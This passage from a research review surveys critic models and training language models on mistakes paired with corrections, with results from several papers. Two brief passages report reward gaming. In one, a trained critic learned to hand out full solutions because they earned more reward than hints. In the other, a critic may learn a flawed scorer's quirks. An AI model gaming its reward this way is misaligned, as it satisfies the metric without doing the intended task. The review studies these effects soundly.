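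### Asking the trained model to check itself

Wang, Yue and Chen tested whether a model trained on 50,000 critiques did better when it criticised its own answers at test time. They tried two methods. In the first, the model solved the problem, criticised its solution and corrected it in a single pass. In the second, it wrote a separate critique and started again if the verdict was negative, up to eight times. With the same small amount of randomness in its output, the model scored 78.8 per cent on MATH when it answered directly, 77.2 with the single pass and 77.9 with separate critiques. Self-criticism did slightly better than direct answering on Minerva-Math at the highest level of randomness, but neither method was worth the extra computing.

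The model judged its own answers inconsistently. When asked how many pairs are possible with four bowls and four glasses, it once answered one and approved that answer, but another time it gave the correct answer, 16, and rejected it.

Wang, Song and colleagues got better results when their 7-billion-parameter model revised another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its revisions lowered the number of correct answers from seven to six before training, but raised it to ten after the model was trained on its own filtered critiques.

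## How are critic models trained, and how good is their criticism?

Critique fine-tuning uses criticism as a training exercise, so nobody has to rely on the critiques. Other researchers train critics to help people judge answers or to help another model revise them. Their errors matter more, because a false criticism can turn a good answer into a bad one.

### Helping people find flaws

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early critic to imitate people's criticisms of summaries. They then asked evaluators to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long text. Some evaluators saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. These evaluators found about 50 per cent more flaws than those working alone, and criticised 78 per cent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54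 per cent.

People may accept critiques that only sound right, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. The researchers therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without it. The people who had written these summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted evaluators'. The model's help thus led to more valid criticisms at almost the same accuracy.

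Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it detects. They compared how well it generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and criticises them, all on one scale. For generation, they measured the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw. For criticism, it writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious criticism is kept.

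If a model picks better answers by discrimination than by criticism, it is responding to something its critiques don't mention. Discrimination did better on summaries, by about as much in large models as in small ones, and also on a logic task. Criticism did better on addition and reading comprehension. A gap in favor of discrimination doesn't prove that the model is withholding a specific objection, because a discriminator can also use clues such as writing style, which may correlate with poor answers without being a fault that anyone could name.

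### Planting bugs in code

A critic that imitates people's criticisms is unlikely to find flaws that people would miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code written by ChatGPT. But raters who don't know what is wrong with the code may not notice that every critique has missed a serious bug, or may be unable to check an obscure claim.

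The researchers' solution, which they call tampering, is to give the rater a known bug. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also run an existing critic on the code, and are supposed to use only bugs that it misses at least once in three tries. The contractor then compares their description with three critiques written by models. They rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, whether it overlooks anything else serious, whether it includes invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it is overall. A reward model is trained to predict the overall ranking, and the critic is then trained with reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often on which critique was better.

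A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search. They make the critic start each comment by quoting a piece of the code, sample four continuations, keep the two that the reward model scores highest, and extend those. After four rounds they have 28 critiques, and choose the one with the highest value of

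reward model's score + w × number of quoted passages

Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 with two quotations, a long one scores 1.4 with five, and each quotation adds w to the total. The short critique ranks higher if w is 0.1 (2.2 to 1.9), but the long one ranks higher if w is 0.3 (2.9 to 2.6). The researchers don't know which value of w would be best for collecting training data.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time, even though the human reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the model-written critiques 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT did when asked for a critique, but more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors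 working alone. They also included fewer false or trivial points than CriticGPT did, partly because they deleted many of its comments.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed the "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received similarly low ratings. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because only the 24 per cent figure is limited to answers it had flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted contractors' ratings would write better code.

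### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Planting bugs takes a lot of skilled work, so most methods reward critics in ways that take less work, such as for a plausible critique, a correct verdict or a better revision. Each of these rewards could go to a critic that has named the wrong fault. Suppose a critic objects to the pen answer, 12 x 2 = 24, on the ground that the price should be in pence. A hurried rater might approve this critique because it sounds reasonable. The critic's verdict that the answer is wrong is also correct. A model that tries again after reading the critique may work through the question more carefully and answer 8.

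In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward the critic for its verdicts, but first teach it to examine each step of a mathematical solution more than once. They noticed that small models tended to repeat each step and approve it. To create better examples, they took solutions in which people had labelled every step right or wrong, and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model criticise the steps one at a time. The model then wrote a second critique of each step, either checking the step by a different method or looking for flaws in the first critique. They kept a solution only if all the second verdicts matched the human labels, and merged each pair of critiques into one. In the data they kept, the first critiques had approved 565 of 4,100 faulty steps, so many of the merged critiques approve a faulty step and then reject it.

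Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 of these long critiques. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for naming the earliest wrong step, or for correctly saying there was none, and 0 otherwise. They scored critics by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a critic that approved everything would score zero. The average score rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after fine-tuning and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning also worked with automatic labels, reaching 63.5. To make these labels, they had another model complete the solution many times from each step and looked for the point after which it never reached the right answer.

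False criticism lowered a model's accuracy when it revised its own work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 74.0 per cent of 500 competition problems, but only 72.2 per cent after revising the solutions that an untrained copy of itself had rejected. The revisions corrected 0.8 per cent of the answers and made 2.6 per cent wrong. When DeepCritic was the critic, revisions corrected 4.6 per cent and made 1.4 per cent wrong, which raised accuracy to 77.2 per cent. DeepCritic's critiques also raised the accuracy of a model ten times its size from 77.0 to 82.0 per cent. Critiques from another small reasoning model led to better revisions of the 7-billion-parameter model's work, but they often included the correct answer, although the critic had been instructed to stop at the first error.

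Requiring the critic to name the wrong step makes a lucky verdict less likely, but the reward still doesn't depend on the critic's reason. This matters in the example Yang and colleagues use to show how their critic, DeepCritic, improved. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even numbers. If x is the smallest of the numbers and y² is the square, then 4x + 12 = y². The solution asserts, without a proper argument, that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be multiples of 4. DeepCritic rejects this as too strong and says y only has to be even.

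But the assertion is true. Since x = (y/2)² − 3 and x is even, y/2 must be odd, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. In the answer, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. The step is at fault because it doesn't justify the assertion. The critique leaves out the fact that x must be even, but it would still earn the full reward because it picks the step that counts as wrong.

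### Checking the reasons

The problem is worse when a critic only has to say which of two answers is better, because a random guess is right half the time. Such critics are in use as generative reward models, which compare two answers in writing before choosing one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 60,000 comparisons for training one, but only 12,000 came with a human critique. They use those critiques to train a helper model that lists the key points a sound critique of the two answers should cover. Another helper marks whether the critic gets each point right, leaves it out or gets it wrong. If there are m right, u missing and e wrong, the critique's quality is

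q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one, so inventing a reason lowers the score more than leaving one out. The reward for a properly formatted critique is 1 + λq if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, where λ sets the weight of the reasons. Covering the expected points therefore can't make up for a wrong verdict.

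The list-writing helper also has to work on the 48,000 comparisons without human critiques, so it continues to train on them. It is rewarded when its lists give higher scores to critiques with the right verdict. Where a human critique exists, its lists must also rank critiques by the quality of their reasons. The finished critic doesn't need either helper.

GPT-5.5 compared critiques from a Gemma 3 12B critic with human ones and judged that 17.1 per cent of the critic's correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques. The figure was 25.8 per cent when the researchers removed q from the reward. The critic trained with q also averaged 70.3 per cent correct verdicts on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 per cent for a critic rewarded only for its verdicts. Li, Wang and colleagues then used each critic to train a chatbot. The chatbot's IFEval score rose from 84.8 to 87.1 per cent with their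 critic and fell to 83.7 per cent with the one rewarded only for verdicts. Better reasons therefore seem to matter for models that learn from the critic.

### Rewarding the critic for results

Researchers can judge a critique indirectly, by the results another model gets after reading it. *RL4F* (2023) did this to train a small critic for a large fixed model, after first teaching the critic to imitate example critiques. Caddie, the method in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), skips the imitation stage and trains an adviser for agents that need many steps to finish a task.

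During training, an agent works on a task until a randomly chosen step. The critic reads the history and writes 16 different pieces of advice. The agent continues from that step once with each piece of advice, and the critic's reward depends on whether the agent succeeds. Training changes only the critic. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

Both the agent and the critic started as Qwen3-4B. The researchers tested them on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed. Kimi K3 is a much larger model.

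| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, searching Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained as a critic | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, untrained as a critic | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The gain on MuSiQue with supplied passages is 25.31 points. The same critic also raised Kimi K3's success rate on these questions from 38.6 to 51.0 per cent, although it had trained only with the small agent. Transfer to other tasks was less reliable. The critic lowered a 27-billion-parameter agent's success rate on DeepDive, a set of web-search questions, from 48.8 to 44.5 per cent, while a critic trained on Wikipedia searches raised it slightly.

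Training the agent directly, with no critic, gave a success rate of 49.7 per cent on the supplied passages, slightly better than having a critic advise it. When Polezhaev and colleagues then trained a new critic for this improved agent, the success rate reached 63.6 per cent, so criticism can evidently help even after an agent stops improving by itself.

The method fails on self-contained tasks such as mathematics problems, where the critic learned within a few hundred training steps to write out solutions for the other model to follow. Solutions can earn more reward than hints. Suppose a general hint leads to success 60 per cent of the time, because the model still has to do the rest of the work. The hint earns an average reward of 0.6, while a correct solution that the model always copies earns the maximum of 1. Training compares different critiques of the same attempt, so it favours the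 solution. The critic learns to solve problems, which may be of little use for advising other models or on other tasks.

Tasks that require searching offer some protection against the critic giving away the answer, because it can't write an answer that depends on evidence the agent hasn't found yet. That protection ends once the agent finds the evidence. In the DeepDive examples that Polezhaev and colleagues print, the agent has found the title of a research paper, and the critic tells it to return that title as the final answer. This is good advice, since the agent might otherwise keep searching, but it is closer to giving the answer than to criticising the attempt.

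### Did the critique cause the improvement?

Even if the critic doesn't give away the answer, a successful revision doesn't show that the criticism was right. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied this in creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. They first had one model revise the same text using critiques from small and large critics. A judge model rated the large critics' critiques higher, but the revisions based on them were, on average, hardly better. When small and large models instead revised a text using the same critique, the large ones followed it more closely and improved the text more.

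Their reward for the critic, TAIScore, is an overall score from 1 to 10 given by a judge model that reads the request, the original text, the critique and the revision. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, whether that aspect of the text improved and whether the result still fits the request. The pence objection would score poorly even if the revised answer were right, because the revision wouldn't have followed from the objection.

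Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a critic and had another copy of the model revise its own texts. Before revision, the texts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored by a model.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| None, just an instruction to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
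| Critique by the much larger gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for critiques that read well | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

About a third of the largest gain therefore required no critique. But a critique of a different text helped less than no critique, so the content of the critiques did matter. TAIScore's advantage shrank when the researchers trained the writing model on the revisions. That model scored 75.96 with the TAIScore critic and 75.63 with the critic rewarded for better revisions.

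The main limitation is that the reward depends on the judge's ability to recognise a real weakness. Kim and colleagues rescored 200 groups of four critiques with Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the same best critique as the original judge in 89.5 per cent of groups. This shows that the reward isn't specific to one judge, but both models could be wrong about good writing in the same way.

### Critics that train alongside the model

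A critic's usefulness also depends on which model receives its criticism. Kim and colleagues trained three critics with different revisers, then used each to train the same Qwen3-8B writer. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B improved the writer by 3.63 points, while the one trained with a small Llama model improved it by 2.29. The writer changes during training, though, so even a well-matched critic can become less suited to it. When they alternated between training the critic and the writer for three rounds, the writer reached 76.72, up from 75.96. Human readers compared 50 pairs of texts and preferred the alternating version in 36 and the other in 5.

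Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, update both models at every training step. An agent attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

ln [ (1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1) ]

The formula gives more credit for the same improvement when the attempt is already good. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Without this adjustment, a critic would get little reward for finding the small faults that remain late in training.

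The method brought Qwen3-4B to an average of 77.9 points across online shopping, household tasks, science experiments and search, compared with 70.6 for GRPO without a critic. With a fixed critic, the average was only 69.5, lower than with no critic at all. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to outdated feedback, but a fixed critic would also have had no training for these tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The critiques themselves are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. In online shopping, 13 per cent of them pointed to a precise error early in training and 42 per cent did so late, as the agent's mistakes became subtler.

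To check that the agent was acting on the criticism, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with the new attempt. The agent addressed the stated problem about 75 per cent of the time early in training and at least 90 per cent later. This suggests that the critiques caused the changes, but it doesn't show that the stated problems were real. The researchers instruct the critic to treat the official score as correct, and both models learn from that score. Li, Jiang and colleagues warn that if the score is flawed, the critic may learn the scorer's quirks and pass them on to the agent. An agent that followed advice based on those quirks would still pass Gemini's check.

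## Do mistakes paired with corrections improve mathematical reasoning?

A simpler approach than training a separate critic is to train a model directly on worked solutions that include a mistake and its correction, then have it solve new problems by itself. Researchers have tried this mostly in mathematics, where a program can check final answers against known ones. The models usually improve, but that doesn't prove the mistakes helped. A correction also adds text, gives the model another solution to a problem and often comes from a stronger model, and any of these could raise accuracy.

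### Corrections written by GPT-4

An and colleagues call their method LEMA, for "learning from mistakes". They gave GPT-4 solutions with wrong final answers and had it identify the wrong step, explain the error and finish the solution from there. In one example, a girl has three jars of marbles. The first holds 80, the second holds twice as many as the first, and the third holds a quarter as many as the first. The wrong solution correctly calculates 160 and 20 for the second and third jars, but adds only those two numbers and gives 180 as the total. GPT-4 identified the addition as the wrong step, explained that it leaves out the first jar, and arrived at 260.

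An and colleagues kept every correction that ended in the right answer. They read 50 corrections and found that 46 identified the wrong step and gave a reasonable explanation. Checking the final answer can't catch all of the poor ones. In one poor correction they print, GPT-4 identifies a valid subtraction as the mistake when the error is in the next step, yet still reaches the right answer.

The filter left 12,523 corrections for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 6,306 for MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers added about 32,000 ordinary solutions to the GSM8K corrections and about 20,000 to the MATH corrections, then fine-tuned five models on each mixture. The models wrote no corrections when tested. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

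| Model | GSM8K, ordinary solutions | GSM8K, with corrections | MATH, ordinary solutions | MATH, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4 | 83.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8 | 71.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9 | 65.7 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6 | 54.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

The gains are small, but all five models also improved on three other test sets. Each figure is for the checkpoint that scored highest on the test, which inflates the scores in both columns. Averaging the best three checkpoints gives similar gains.

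On GSM8K, the models trained with corrections had 45,000 training examples and the others had 32,000. An and colleagues therefore built a set of 45,000 ordinary solutions by cutting each correction down to its corrected solution. This set has the same problems and GPT-4 solutions, and lacks only the mistakes and the comments on them. Training with the full corrections still worked better for all five models except the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B.

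The full corrections are also longer, so the researchers ran another comparison in which both training sets had 5.8 million tokens. LLaMA-2-70B scored 83.5 per cent with corrections and 82.1 with extra ordinary solutions, while LLaMA-2-13B scored 65.7 and 64.2 respectively. The difference for the larger model is about 18 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance in a single comparison, though the same pattern appears repeatedly. Another million tokens of ordinary solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B's score only to 82.2 per cent, perhaps because more solutions to the same problems contain little new information.

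An and colleagues then removed one part of the corrections at a time. LLaMA-2-70B did clearly worse without the explanation or without the corrected solution. Removing the statement of which step was wrong mattered less, probably because the other two parts already make that clear.

The researchers also checked whether reading wrong solutions had made the models more likely to produce them. It seems that it hadn't, because the models trained with corrections favoured the corrected solutions over the wrong ones by a wider margin than the models trained on ordinary solutions did. However, the researchers measured this on the correction data itself, so it doesn't show how the models treat new mistakes.

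The method needs a capable model to write the corrections. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote them, nearly half of a sample of 20 were poor. GPT-4 corrected 37.5 per cent of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions to MATH training problems but only 8.0 per cent of its own, presumably because the problems it gets wrong are harder.

### Solutions that take back a wrong step

Retry data, in which each correction immediately follows the wrong step, might instead teach a model to correct its errors as it writes. Ye and colleagues wanted to be certain that the errors were real and the corrections were right, and they didn't trust a language model to supply them. GPT-4o sometimes still called a wrong solution correct after they told it which line was wrong.

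They used a program to generate the problems instead. Each problem describes a set of quantities, such as the numbers of bags in various school rooms, most of which depend on others. The arithmetic is easy, since all calculations use whole numbers modulo 23. The hard part is ordering the steps, because the model can compute a quantity only when it knows everything that quantity depends on. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early.

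Suppose a shop has 5 shelves, each shelf holds 3 more boxes than the shop has shelves, and each box holds twice as many pens as a shelf has boxes. How many pens are in a box? A solution in the style of the retry data would be:

> Shelves: 5. Pens in a box: BACK. Boxes on a shelf: 3 + 5 = 8. Pens in a box: 2 x 8 = 16.

The solution turns to the pens before it has the number of boxes, and the marker BACK withdraws that step. The program inserts a false start like this before each correct step with probability r, called the retry rate. After each false start it may insert another, again with probability r, so the average number of false starts per step is

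r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

This is a quarter of a false start per step when r is 0.2, and one per step when r is 0.5.

Ye and colleagues pretrained models on such solutions and compared them with a model pretrained on error-free ones. Every model saw the same number of tokens, so extra text can't explain the success of a model with a higher retry rate. Such a model actually saw fewer problems, because the false starts used up tokens. In the medium-sized version, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. The table shows the percentage of these hardest problems that the models solved when the question came before the description.

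| Retry rate | Loss on every token | False starts masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.1 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

The models improved as the number of mistakes in their training data grew, even when half of all steps began with at least one. Masking the wrong steps, so that they weren't training targets, made little difference. Averaged over the test sets, accuracy at a retry rate of 0.5 was 97.5 per cent without masking and 97.7 with it, compared with 91.8 for the error-free model. Contrary to the researchers' worries, using the wrong steps as targets didn't make the models error-prone, and masking them didn't remove the advantage over error-free training.

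The trained models also rarely made the mistakes they were trained on. At a retry rate of 0.2, without masking, they withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, and they still found the shortest solutions. Ye and colleagues explain this by the way the probability of an error is divided among many possible wrong steps. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not, and the retry rate is 0.5. Each correct choice has a probability of 0.25, while each false start has a probability of only 0.5 / 8, or about 0.06. A model that writes the most probable continuation will therefore choose a correct one, even though half of the training examples at that point begin with an error. The models still withdrew two to four steps per problem at a retry rate of 0.5, and masking reduced that number.

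The explanation depends on the errors differing from one another, but people often make the same mistake. Most people who get the price of the 12 pens wrong probably overlook the same phrase. If one error is more common than the correct step, the error is the most probable continuation. Weston's early dialogue experiments had a similar weakness. But retry data follows each error with its correction, so a model that learned to make the error might waste steps and still reach the right answer.

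### Noticing an error and repairing it

Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect errors in the model pretrained on error-free solutions. Just after the model names a quantity, the probe uses the model's internal activity to predict whether that quantity is ready to be computed. The probe was right 99 per cent of the time over all quantities, but it detected only about 60 per cent of the model's actual mistakes.

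They then used the probe to help the model. Whenever it detected an error, software deleted the sentence and the model generated a new one, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest medium-sized problems, this time with the question at the end, accuracy rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. Pretraining on retry data raised it to about 95 per cent.

Missed errors account for part of the shortfall, since a perfect detector would have helped considerably more. But deleting a sentence also removes any record of the error and leaves the model with the same probabilities as before, so it makes a different choice only by chance. A model trained on retry data still has the error in its context and has learned what should follow it.

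In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a gap between the two skills even in models trained to correct errors. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Only the admission and the correct step were training targets.

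To test a model, the researchers gave it a solution that stopped just after an error. On multiplication, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised every inserted error and corrected 99 per cent of them. It did worse on errors made by a model trained only on correct solutions, of which it recognised 78 per cent and corrected 40 per cent. When it failed to correct one of these errors, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn separate procedures for calculating a step and checking it, without learning to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

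Training on errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. It raised accuracy on Sudoku by about 10 points for two of the three models and not at all for the third. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, which should have made it a favourable test.

### Adding the skill after pretraining

Most developers start from a model that somebody else pretrained, and many fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The rank determines how many parameters are added. Ye and colleagues took the model they had pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on retry data with a retry rate of 0.2. The table shows accuracy on the same problems as before, with 23 operations and the question first.

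| Training | Loss on every token | False starts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 78.3 | – |
| Followed by LoRA, lowest rank | 59.4 | 73.0 |
| Followed by LoRA, highest rank | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Followed by training of all parameters | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Retry data from the start | 88.3 | 90.9 |

LoRA did not teach the model the skill at any rank. Masking the false starts also mattered far more than in pretraining. At the lowest rank, the model lost 19 points without masking and 5 with it. Presumably the added parameters were enough to learn the errors but too few to learn the repairs. The finding that masking is unnecessary therefore shouldn't be applied to this kind of fine-tuning.

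Training all the parameters did work, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so it was closer to a second round of pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues strongly advise developers to include mistakes and corrections in the pretraining data. However, their evidence comes from models trained only on these generated problems, and a general-purpose model's training data will include at least some examples of people correcting themselves.

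An and colleagues used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, for the results in the table above, and their models improved. This isn't really a contradiction, because LEMA doesn't require a model to repair anything while it solves a problem. They also had GPT-4 invent new problems and corrected the mistakes models made on those. These extra corrections helped only slightly with QLoRA, but training all the parameters raised LLaMA-2-70B's score on MATH from 25.0 to 29.3 per cent.

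A model fine-tuned with QLoRA has also learned to backtrack. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B explore small Sudoku puzzles while a checker identified the dead ends. They then trained it to respond to a dead end by naming the earlier step to return to. On a mixed set of puzzles, its solve rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct solutions, and on the hardest puzzles it was 18 points higher. Its training data also included correct steps it had found itself, so the failures may not explain the whole gain. The task was also easier than in Ye and colleagues' experiment, because software removed the failed steps after the model named the step to return to.

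### Mistakes that need no expert

A program that generates a problem can also generate genuine errors for it, but nobody can do that for ordinary mathematics texts. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method that requires no understanding of the solution. They took a random later step from a correct solution, inserted its opening words at an earlier point and added the marker. In the shop example, this could produce the false start shown above, because the pens come later in the solution. However, some steps can come in either order, so the method sometimes marks a correct step as a mistake.

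The table compares average accuracy over all the test sets.

| Retry rate | Exact mistakes | Mistakes taken from later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 |

The error-free model scored 91.8, so the fake mistakes were about as useful as exact ones at low rates. At a rate of 0.5, they did serious harm. The model may have learned to withdraw its own valid steps because so many valid steps were withdrawn in the training data. Ye and colleagues did find that models trained on fake mistakes withdrew more steps than models trained on exact ones.

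Ye and colleagues also tried inserting any quantity from the problem that the solution hadn't yet used, whether or not the solution needed it. This worked less well, with a best average of 93.5 per cent. They conclude that the model mainly learns not to skip steps.

### From invented problems to database queries

Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, applied the method of inserting mistakes automatically to a practical task, translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning steps behind the known queries for 9,135 training questions. A program then inserted later steps too early and followed each with a marker and the correct step. The researchers trained all 1.5 billion parameters of OpenCoder, a coding model, and gave it the exact tables and columns that each question needed.

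OpenCoder's accuracy on 1,534 test questions was 30.0 per cent before training and 54.7 per cent after training on error-free steps. Training with a retry rate of 0.2 or 0.3 gave 58.7 per cent, and the other three rates gave between 56.5 and 57.6. The best gain over error-free training was therefore 4 points, or about 61 questions, much smaller than the 16-point gain on Ye and colleagues' hardest problems. Their pattern on difficult questions didn't appear here either. On questions labelled "challenging", error-free training scored 39.5 per cent and the retry versions ranged from 34.6 to 43.3, with three of the five below the error-free result. Raczkowska and colleagues point out that these labels don't correspond well to the number of reasoning steps.

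Unlike Ye and colleagues, Raczkowska and colleagues didn't equalise the number of tokens. The retry versions contain the same questions plus the inserted errors, so some of the gain may come from the longer texts. They argue against a related possibility, that the errors merely act as useful noise, because the model was less confident in the words before a marker than in the words after it. But the inserted errors were random, unlike the correct steps, so a model that had learned only the format would show the same difference.

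A probe of the untrained OpenCoder recognised wrong steps with 82 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This supports the earlier finding that models can detect errors before they are trained to correct them. The researchers also report that LoRA was ineffective, with LoRA models scoring between 11.7 and 50.1 per cent, all below the model trained on error-free steps. However, they trained all of that model's parameters and didn't try LoRA on error-free steps, so the low scores may be due to LoRA itself rather than the mistakes.

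### Larger models and real mathematics

In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each text starts with an attempt that stops at its first wrong step, followed by a short comment on the error and a correct solution that either repairs the step or starts again with a different approach. LLaMA3-8B made some of the errors, and GPT-4o wrote the others on purpose, imitating mistakes that such models commonly make, like misreading the question.

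LLaMA3-8B solved 38.3 per cent of the MATH test problems after training on about 89,000 of these texts, compared with 31.8 per cent after training on nearly as many ordinary solutions by GPT-4o. DeepSeekMath-7B solved 50.6 per cent after training on the texts with errors and 45.5 per cent after training on the ordinary solutions. These gains are larger than those from LEMA, but the texts with errors are longer than the ordinary solutions, and Pan and colleagues matched only the number of examples, not their length.

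The wrong attempts had to stop at the first error. When the researchers left them whole, LLaMA3-8B's score on MATH fell to 22.8 per cent, far below the result with ordinary solutions. A whole attempt contains much more wrong reasoning and reaches a wrong answer before any correction. This suggests that immediate correction is an important part of why Ye and colleagues' data works, as a false start there is only a few words long.

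Using only the mistakes LLaMA3-8B had made itself lowered the score to 32.1 per cent, even with the same number of texts. This is surprising, because a model should most need to learn to correct its own mistakes. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to a narrower range of errors.

Error-free data can also do better if the problems are well chosen. DART-Math, a dataset of correct solutions that includes more solutions for harder problems, brought LLaMA3-8B to 42.6 per cent on MATH with about 91,000 examples. A different model wrote those solutions, so the comparison isn't exact. Concentrating on harder problems also raised the score of Pan and colleagues' method by 6.5 points, to 44.8 per cent. That gain was as large as the method's original lead over training on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions.

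The difficulty of the problems also complicates the results for reasoning models, which write long solutions and already correct themselves to some extent. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters without a teacher. They had the models attempt 3,000 hard mathematics problems, cut each failed attempt in half, and had the model continue from the first half five times. They then trained the model on the continuations that reached the right answer, with the failed half masked. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of the models' own correct solutions.

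On the AIME 2025 competition, the smaller model scored 37.5 per cent after training on recoveries and 34.7 per cent after training on correct solutions. The larger model scored 45.3 and 43.3 per cent respectively. AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain from recoveries amounts to less than one problem, although the researchers averaged over 32 tries at each. Training on recoveries also gave higher scores on all six other tests, two of them in programming, by between 0.3 and 3.3 points.

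Nobody checked whether the failed halves contained an error, so some of the recoveries may be ordinary solutions whose first half was correct. The two sets of training data probably differ in difficulty too. Problems that the model always solves produce no failed attempts, so they can appear only among the correct solutions, while problems that it always fails can appear only among the recoveries. Chen and colleagues matched the number of solutions in the two sets but not the problems. An and colleagues had removed this difference by reusing the corrected solutions as ordinary ones, and an advantage of about one and a half points remained on GSM8K.

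## Why does training on corrections often fail to teach self-correction?

In mathematics, training on corrections mostly improved models' ability to solve new problems. Self-correction is a narrower skill, in which a model finds and repairs an error in its own answer without outside help. Researchers often test it by asking a question, telling the model that its answer may contain an error, and asking for a second answer without revealing whether the first was right.

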